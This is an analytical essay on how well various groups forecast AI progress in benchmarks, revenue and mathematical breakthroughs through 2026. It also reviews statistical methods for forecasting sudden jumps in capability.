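| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results surprised both groups, the superforecasters more than the experts. If they were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 500 under the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters', a ratio of 65 to one in the experts' favour. But they were not independent, because better language models raised all four at once, as with the survey milestones. If they are counted as a single event, the ratio is only between two and four to one. The experts' 8.6% for the olympiad was also close to Christiano's 8%.

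On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

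Superforecasters expected less change, which made them more accurate on both climate questions but less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change algorithm's good average is therefore little reason to rely on it for forecasting large advances in AI.

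The tournament was also meant to show whose views on long-term risk deserve the most trust. It couldn't, because accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of those risks.

Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, found that forecasters had also underestimated AI test scores in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, even though that tournament offered money for accuracy. *Language models surprised us* describes experts who were still strikingly conservative in some of their forecasts even after the large gains of 2022.

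### The AI Digest survey for 2025

People who follow AI closely and expect fast progress did better. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 of its followers about what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, though usually for five years or less.

| Measure | Best figure shown to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
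|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
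| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because some respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, with the announcement in the middle. They put o3's FrontierMath score at about 24%, which already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The overall median was 40% only because later respondents had seen o3's result.

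Forecasters made their largest error on Cybench, where they guessed too low. Based on a few dozen written explanations, Epoch suggests that some forecasters judged the test to be hard without extrapolating earlier scores, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. On SWE-Bench, forecasters guessed seven points too high, though they gave sensible reasons for expecting fast progress, such as the effort companies put into that test.

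The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster correctly thought it likely that the ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy would rise from low to medium, but gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, which it did. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give a novice much help.

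People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made more aggressive forecasts than the rest, but were no more accurate. Someone who considers AI tests a poor guide to real work can expect scores to rise quickly and still think it will be decades before machines do every job.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that answers new questions about every month for three years, on subjects from electricity use to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the first three rounds, which drew on 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

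Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. For a quantity such as a test score, each person gives the three values that they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. This makes it possible to separate each panellist's own uncertainty from disagreement between panellists. On average, the two contributed about equally to the spread of the experts' forecasts.

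People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, made up 28% of the experts who answered but 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI companies made up 8% of those who answered and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights to correct for both imbalances, and the results barely changed.

**FrontierMath.** In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected the best score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. Todd, who joined the panel that August, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most panellists. The scores went like this:

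| Date | Best FrontierMath score |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% |
| December 2024 | about 24% |
| December 2025 | 40.7% |
| September 2026 | 94% |

The last figure isn't directly comparable with the others. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that addressed errors in 42% of them. If a third of the original problems were impossible to get right, a score of 40.7% meant solving about 61% of the sound ones, and no AI could have reached the 75% that the panel expected. The rise to 94% therefore exaggerates the progress made in 2026, though the panel's forecast was still years too late.

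By then AI had nearly solved the hardest part of FrontierMath too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the research-level problems. Epoch has since moved on to problems that nobody had solved. On the 68 such problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem, and four other AI systems scored zero.

In late 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

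A reader pointed out that this score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. Because the question is about the best score by any model, lucky results can only push the answer up. But luck is a poor explanation for the 53% that Todd gives as the best score by the end of 2025.

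The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

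By then, superforecasters had become slightly more optimistic than the experts, with a median date of 2028 for an eight-hour time horizon, compared with 2030. In the nine months since the first round, they had raised their estimates of AI's overall impact by about twice as much as the experts had. In the tournament four years earlier, they had been by far the more sceptical group. They seem to have learned from being wrong, which is some evidence in their favour.

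### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In his view, a good rule would have been to expect whatever company leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

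That scoring is generous, since it allows a prediction three times as long as stated to come true. Many of the leaders' statements are also hard to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* collects several. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Neither gave a probability or a test for whether the prediction had come true.

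The *AI 2027* scenario is easier to check. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he considered. Its forecast of AI companies' earnings was too low. It had the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

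Todd's own record was mixed. Three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and the two that missed both predicted much slower progress than occurred. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

His comparison covers a single period in which AI moved fast, so anyone who always predicts fast progress would look accurate. The same habit would have produced very inaccurate forecasts about hydrogen. The comparison is good evidence that the sceptics were wrong about 2025 and 2026, but we can't yet tell from it whether the company leaders were right because of good judgement or just optimism.

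### Sorting the misses

A forecast can be too low because the forecaster ignored a visible trend, because the trend changed, or because capability jumped. Each cause calls for a different remedy. Bad starting figures also explain part of several misses.

| Miss | What mainly went wrong |
|---|---|
| Time horizon for the end of 2026 | Forecasters continued an old trend after it had changed |
| FrontierMath by 2030 | Forecasters expected less than the current trend, which then sped up |
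| Cybench in 2025 | Some forecasters ignored the trend, and all had an outdated starting score |
| AI revenue in 2025 | Growth sped up, and the starting figure was outdated |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Too little data to separate a trend from a jump |
| Olympiad gold | Almost no earlier trend |
| FrontierMath forecasts made before o3 | A large single step, the closest case to a jump |

Time horizons are the clearest case. The median expert forecast a rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December, which implies a doubling every 7.1 months. That is almost exactly METR's long-run trend, but progress had sped up two years earlier. With the 135-day doubling time that Greenblatt had estimated for 2025, the forecast would have been about 5.6 hours. Todd forecast six hours and seemed to be on track in October.

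For longer tasks, the experts predicted slower progress than even the old trend implied. At one doubling every seven months, a time horizon of 1.5 hours reaches eight hours in about 17 months, which is September 2027. The experts' median forecast for eight hours was 2030.

Something similar happened with FrontierMath, where the best score rose by 0.78 in log-odds during 2025. Another two years at that rate would have taken it past 75% in late 2027, about three years before the date the panel forecast. This comparison relies partly on hindsight, because panellists had seen only half of 2025 when they answered, but AI Digest's respondents had already forecast a score of 40% for the end of that year. Todd admits that he made a related mistake by underrating how much progress a small rise from a low score represents.

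The survey materials listed 35% as the best score on Cybench, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had measured 45%. The median forecast of 62% implied a gain of 1.11 in log-odds from 35%. The same gain from 45% gives 71%, so the wrong starting score could account for nine of the 20 points by which the forecast fell short.

Revenue had the same problem. The $4.7 billion shown to forecasters relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Forecasters expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would have given $22 billion from the correct baseline. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew 4.8 times, while many respondents reasoned from rates of two to three times a year. Growth then sped up again, taking revenue past the roughly $76 billion that 4.8 times a year would have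 produced by the end of July 2026.

The best candidate for a true jump is o3. It raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% in one step, a gain of 2.7 in log-odds, which is as much as three and a half years of progress at the 2025 rate. But FrontierMath was only weeks old, so there was no earlier rate to compare it with. The Claude Mythos preview doubled the 80% time horizon, which put it at most about four months ahead of the recent trend. Neither is close to a moderate jump on AI Impacts' scale.

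So most of these forecasters needed only to notice how fast AI was already progressing and allow for some further acceleration, not to foresee a rare breakthrough. That was harder in early 2025 than it looks now. Todd says it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, and that his forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. This was reasonable after a few months of unusual data. By April 2026 the faster rate had lasted two years, so a median forecast that still matched the old rate is much harder to defend.

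The three test scores in the 2022 tournament are harder to classify. Trend extrapolation did well across the 38 questions as a whole, but most of them had nothing to do with AI, so the result doesn't show that it would have predicted the MATH or MMLU scores.

### How the wording changes the answer

A forecast of a rare event may depend more on the form of the question than on what the forecaster knows. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) cites a survey that the institute published in 2023. The median answer for the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the survey asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for "1 in X" and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

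The two answers differ by a factor of 750,000. For a population of eight billion, one implies 400 million expected deaths and the other about 530. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would get very different advice from similar people.

Neither format is obviously right. On a percentage scale, 1% feels very small, although it is far too high for an event that should be one in a million. Examples such as lightning strikes can pull answers down just as arbitrarily. The format probably matters much less for events that people consider reasonably likely. Still, the difference between 2.3% and 8.6% for the olympiad gold seems less reliable than the decimal places make it look, because both are in the range where people find probabilities hardest to express.

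Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the panel's report, replied that this was a problem with measuring low probabilities and shouldn't count against survey questions in general. Most of the panel's questions are about events with mid-range probabilities, and its organisers are testing how much the wording of a question affects the answers.

One question had already caused trouble. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked experts what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match for actual progress. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress, but the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

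A predicted share of votes isn't a probability, however. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening, and that 90% of the panel will vote for it if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. If the expert averages over both possibilities, the predicted vote is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 3%, or 23%, which happens to match the probability. But another expert with the same view who reports the most likely vote will answer 3%. The published average doesn't show which method the experts used. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its wording.

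Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even "slow" progress included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. There was no option for AI standing still, and calling so much progress slow may have led people to make higher forecasts. Murphy answered that the slow scenario is the "best match" for any slower progress too, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario. Even if the wording raised the panel's forecasts, they were still much too low for mathematics and programming.

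## Forecasts that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem

The expert panel that underestimated progress on FrontierMath also forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a question with hardly any past cases to go on. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), two are about shapes (the Poincaré and Hodge conjectures) and two come from physics (the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the Yang–Mills problem, which is about elementary particles). The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is about which equations have solutions, and P versus NP is about computing.

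By the start of 2026, people had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman put a proof online in 2002, and the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him the prize in 2010, but he turned down the money.

### Base rates from human mathematicians

The simplest base rate is one solution in the 25 years since the announcement. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next five years is

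$$1 - e^{-5/25} \approx 18\%$$

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, thought this too generous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he points out that the problems are much older than the prizes. The Navier–Stokes equations date from 1822, for instance, and P versus NP from 1971. He puts the average age at roughly 100 years, which makes one solution in about 700 problem-years. Six remaining problems over five years add 30 problem-years, so the chance becomes

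$$1 - e^{-30/700} \approx 4\%$$

The 4% estimate is too low even for human mathematicians. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose problems that were still open in 2000, so none of them could have been solved before then. Fermat's Last Theorem was famous enough for the list, but Andrew Wiles had already proved it in the 1990s.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, an AI Impacts study, reduces this problem by including already-solved conjectures. It takes conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and estimates the share still open after a given number of years. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. At that rate, the chance that at least one of six problems is solved within five years is 1 − 2^(−30/117), or about 16%. This sample has biases too, since people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually proved it.

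So 16% to 18% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that people would solve another problem by 2030, but it gives no information about AI's chance of solving one, since AI had solved none.

### What forecasters expected

The panel estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in that survey round between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Metaculus had a stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024).

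| Forecaster | Forecast | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 survey | 50% by about 2054 | A leading lab could build an AI that solves such a problem |
| Panel's experts | 20.4% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI solves it or helps substantially, and the Clay Institute recognises the solution |
| Panel's superforecasters | 20.5% by 2030 | Same |
| Mayland | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 | Same |
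| Metaculus, August 2025 | 26.8% before 2030, 50% by August 2035 | AI works independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result |

The panel's 20% is close to the human base rate, but that rate gives only about 45% over the 15 years to 2040, and the experts said 60%. They evidently expected AI to make a difference, mostly after 2030.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. At a rate of one solution every 25 years, people alone would have had a 9% chance of solving a problem in those 28 months. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights.

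Another Metaculus question, posted by isinlor (2020), asked whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem. In November 2025 the forecast was 38%. Taken at face value, this means AI was about 0.6 times as likely as people to solve it first (38/62). If people solve one every 25 years and AI solves them at a constant 0.6 times that rate, AI has only an 11% or 12% chance of solving one in five years.

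Mayland was more optimistic than most of the panel, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Later press reports suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis's remark was a serious estimate or hype. He also allowed for Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and the reverse, so a problem that had defeated mathematicians for a century might not be as hard for AI. When he imagined his forecast failing, he thought he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it.

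### What happened in 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof using an unreleased model, and that OpenAI checked it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had exploited leaked details of their work. OpenAI denies having seen the work.

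Four weeks later, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 problems, and that it described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs.

One paper in the release brought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis closer. The hypothesis is about a function that governs how regularly prime numbers are spaced. If it is true, all the function's zeros still in question lie on the centre line of a certain strip. The model ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip, whereas mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a thin sliver.

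On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the formal version as 17 million lines of Lean.

These were the most famous of many results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. The most resolved in any earlier year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved in total from 1992 to 2025.

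On AI Impacts' measure, that is a jump of more than 33 years, because mathematicians had needed more than 34 years to resolve as many. It would count as a moderate jump, and the main measures of AI capability have shown nothing like it. But a proof is an all-or-nothing task, so steady improvement in AI could have produced the same burst of solutions.

### Solving a problem and winning the prize

None of this has yet settled the panel's question. The Clay Institute recognises a solution only if a suitable outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. Mayland lowered his forecast to 2% because he noticed that recognition by the end of 2027 would require publication by the end of 2025. Todd forecast 7%, although Mayland was probably more optimistic about AI.

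The same rule makes the panel's 20% hard to interpret. Suppose a forecaster thought AI had a 50% chance of solving a problem by the end of 2028, and that the institute would then have a 40% chance of recognising the solution by the end of 2030. The forecaster's correct answer to the panel's question would be 20%, despite the 50% chance of a solution.

Recognition could easily come after 2030. Perelman waited more than seven years, and a similar wait for Navier–Stokes would last until late 2033. Computer checking should shorten the search for errors, but the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says that acceptance also depends on understanding. It describes the Riemann proof as found and formally verified, but says that the path to a human understanding of it will probably be arduous.

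If the institute recognises neither solution by the end of 2030, Mayland's 40% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.16, and the superforecasters' 20.5% will get a better score, 0.04. Anyone who used those scores to decide whose judgement about AI to trust would wrongly choose the superforecasters.

However, the detailed terms of the questions explain the errors in only some of the forecasts. The AI researchers surveyed were forecasting what a lab could build, with no waiting period for a prize, and their median forecast was still 28 years too late. Todd calls his own estimate "woefully off".

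### Why the human rate was a poor guide

All three base rates describe how fast people solve problems. That speed depends on how many mathematicians there are, how long each takes to learn a field, and how many will risk years on a problem that may defeat them. AI has different limits. Leech and colleagues put the average cost of a result in the October release at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. (The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis probably took much more.)

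At that price, a low success rate can still produce many solutions. The model made progress on only 372 of the 4,000 problems it tried (about 9%), but it fully solved about 234 of those (63%). If people solved the same 4,000 problems at the rate Bergal found for well-known conjectures, they would solve about 24 a year. The comparison is loose because many of the 4,000 were probably easier or had attracted less effort than conjectures with their own Wikipedia pages.

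AI can also draw on techniques from distant fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats a common saying that each mathematician has only a few tricks. One of his is to replace a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. OpenAI's model used this trick, and two papers that build on it, to solve two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. A person would rarely both know Sauer's work and be working on each of those problems.

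The main error was using the wrong reference class. The human rate was a decent estimate of what people would do without AI, and nothing in 2026 shows otherwise.

### Whether this is evidence of a heavy tail

Someone looking only at the yearly counts of solved problems might see 2026 as an extreme draw from a heavy-tailed distribution. If those counts followed a power law with α = 1.5, a year that broke the record of four would have a 4% chance (8^−1.5) of reaching 32.

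The timing suggests instead that the process changed. If one Millennium problem were solved every 25 years, the chance of a second solution within 73 days of the first would be about 0.8%. Hundreds of less famous problems were also solved in the same few months, which a single freak success would not explain. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, that AI's mathematical ability had improved dramatically "over the last few months".

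The two explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. If the jump was an extreme draw from an unchanged distribution, the number of solutions should fall back to a handful a year. If AI has changed the process, solutions should keep coming until the remaining problems are too hard for it. A list of 100 problems will be a poor guide to when that happens, because at 64 solutions a year it would soon run out.

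This doesn't rule out heavy tails elsewhere in mathematics. A few theorems may well account for most of the value of the whole wave, but a count that weights every solved problem equally can't show that.

### What forecasters could have noticed in 2025

Hassabis's remark was the most specific sign. A year and a half from the beginning of 2025 is mid-2026, so he was only a couple of months early, although a rival company reached the result first. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, with predicting the progress in mathematics in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

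Navier–Stokes also looked more promising than its age suggested. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says that breakthroughs in the surrounding field had raised hopes in recent years that the problem would soon be solved. A base rate that treats all six problems alike omits this case-specific evidence, which Kahneman and Tversky called singular information. People usually give such information too much weight, but here it would have helped forecasters.

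The test scores were harder to interpret. AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025, and its FrontierMath score was rising fast, but those problems had known answers. Mayland said he didn't know whether such tests were a useful reference class. The scores were good evidence that 2054 was too late but much weaker evidence for 2026 in particular. AI's progress astonished even specialists. Tim Santens, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had considered the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction".

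It was also reasonable to expect no immediate solution. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa, 73 forecasters put the chance of a solution before July 2025 at 1%, and none came.

By the middle of 2026, forecasters had more reason to expect an early solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that by July, AI had made significant contributions to research mathematics on its own, for example on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Yet in June, the median Metaculus forecast for when AI would independently solve a Millennium Prize Problem was December 2035, four months later than it had been the previous August. Only 17 people had forecast on that question, and some may not have updated their forecasts recently.

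## Forecasting methods that allow for jumps

A forecaster can allow for jumps without knowing what will cause them. This requires estimating the probability of a jump and the range of possible sizes, and methods differ mainly in the source of those estimates.

### Fitting the tail

Engineers often use a method called peaks over threshold to estimate how bad a very rare storm could be. They choose a high threshold, keep every observation above it and fit a curve to the excesses. TU Delft's *Peak Over Threshold & GPD* recommends this for short records. Ten years of hourly measurements contain only ten yearly maximums but may include many more values above the threshold.

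The curve is the generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(X > x \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here u is the threshold, σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with α = 1/ξ, a ξ of zero gives an exponential, and a negative ξ gives a tail with an upper limit. Theorems from the 1970s justify this choice by showing that, for a very wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold come close to this curve. Multiplying by the share of observations above u gives the overall chance of exceeding x.

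The results can depend heavily on the threshold. *A Review of Extreme Value Threshold Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification* (Scarrott and MacDonald, 2012) uses daily rainfall in Fort Collins as an example. A threshold of 0.395 inches leaves over 1,000 days and gives a ξ of 0.21. A threshold of 1.2 inches leaves 138 days and gives a ξ of 0.003, which makes the tail practically exponential. The standard diagnostic plots could justify either threshold. But on a day with more than 1.2 inches of rain, the chance of more than 10 inches is about 1 in 1,700 under the first fit and 1 in 650,000 under the second.

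There are too few AI records to estimate α reliably. One common rule keeps only the largest √n cases, so 40 records would leave about six, and the standard error of α would be about 40% of the estimate. The rate of AI progress has also changed since 2024, so the records don't all come from the same process. Including data on bridges, ships and telegraphs would supply more cases, but it requires assuming that AI progress jumps the way progress in those technologies did.

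### A trend with random jumps

A simpler approach is to extrapolate the trend and add jumps that arrive at random. Suppose jumps come once every ten years on average, each is worth at least one year of progress, and their mean size is three years. Over the next three years the expected number of jumps is 0.3, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. The chance of at least one jump of size s or more is

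$$1 - e^{-0.3 \times P(\text{size} \ge s)}$$

| Size of jump | Power law (minimum 1, α = 1.5) | 1 plus an exponential with mean 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years or more | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| 10 years or more | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 20 years or more | 0.3% | 0.002% |

Both distributions have the same minimum and mean. The exponential makes moderate jumps more likely, but the two curves cross at just under seven years. At 20 years, the power law gives a probability about 150 times the exponential's, so the choice of curve matters most for very large jumps.

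The central forecast hardly changes, because there is a 74% chance of no jump. A forecaster should also check whether the trend already includes past jumps, since adding new ones would then count jumps twice.

The weakest input is the frequency of jumps. The two ways of applying AI Impacts' base rate to AI differ by a factor of more than 100, and for rare jumps the model's answer is nearly proportional to the frequency. The model also assumes that the underlying rate of progress stays the same, although most of the recent misses came from trend changes. A 20% chance that progress doubles in speed for the whole three years would alone give a 20% chance of three extra years of progress, whereas jumps of three years or more have only a 6% chance under the power law and 10% under the exponential. A useful version of this model would therefore vary the trend as well as add jumps.

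### Weighing several reference classes

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates when AI will be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. It starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). If every year since 1956 counts as a failed attempt, this gives a 20% chance of success by 2036. But Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years.

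Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-year chance of 1/X, based on reference classes. In his preferred version, the chance of success in the next m years, after n years of failure, is

$$\frac{m}{X - 1 + n + m}$$

| Reference class | First-year chance | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
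| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

He combined these by judgement and settled on about 1/300. After 64 years of failure, that gives a 16/379, or 4.2%, chance of success in the next 16 years.

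Counting attempts by years of researchers' work gives 8%, and counting them by growth in computing power gives 15%, because research work and computing power were both increasing fast enough to fit many more attempts into the 16 years. Davidson gave each of the three versions a weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that such AI can never exist. The combined estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

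The method deliberately leaves out how capable AI already is, so forecasters have to update the probability it gives. Suppose someone starts at 8% and decides that the progress since 2021 was ten times as likely if such AI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. The odds rise from 0.087 to 0.87, a probability of 47%. By late 2026, the size of that update matters much more than whether the starting point was 4% or 8%.

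Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. The estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class and how he combined the figures. His highest average came from what happens to other species when a much more capable one appears, and his lowest from known extinction risks such as asteroids.

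Even within one class, the estimate depends on the averaging rule. For species that went extinct after a more capable one appeared, the weighted arithmetic mean is 6.7% and the weighted geometric mean is 0.5%. No past invention has wiped out humanity, so for inventions he used the formula 0.5/(n + 1), where n is the number of harmless inventions. This gives 6.3% if inventions are grouped into seven broad categories and 0.6% if 80 are counted separately.

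Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers one class with another. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must accept to reach a high or low probability. That is useful, though more for understanding disagreements than for determining the probability.

### Structural models

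A structural model describes what drives progress and simulates it many times, drawing different values for the uncertain quantities each time. The AI Futures Project's model forecasts when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It combines an estimate of the capability this requires with projections of growth in computing and research, and it accounts for automation speeding up the research.

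This method can produce an acceleration that doesn't appear in past trends, but it requires many guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters. One of them sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it can move the forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate the required capability, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. In a simplified version of the latter, the speed-up minus one doubles at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current speed-up of 2 times, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20 times, which gives

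$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

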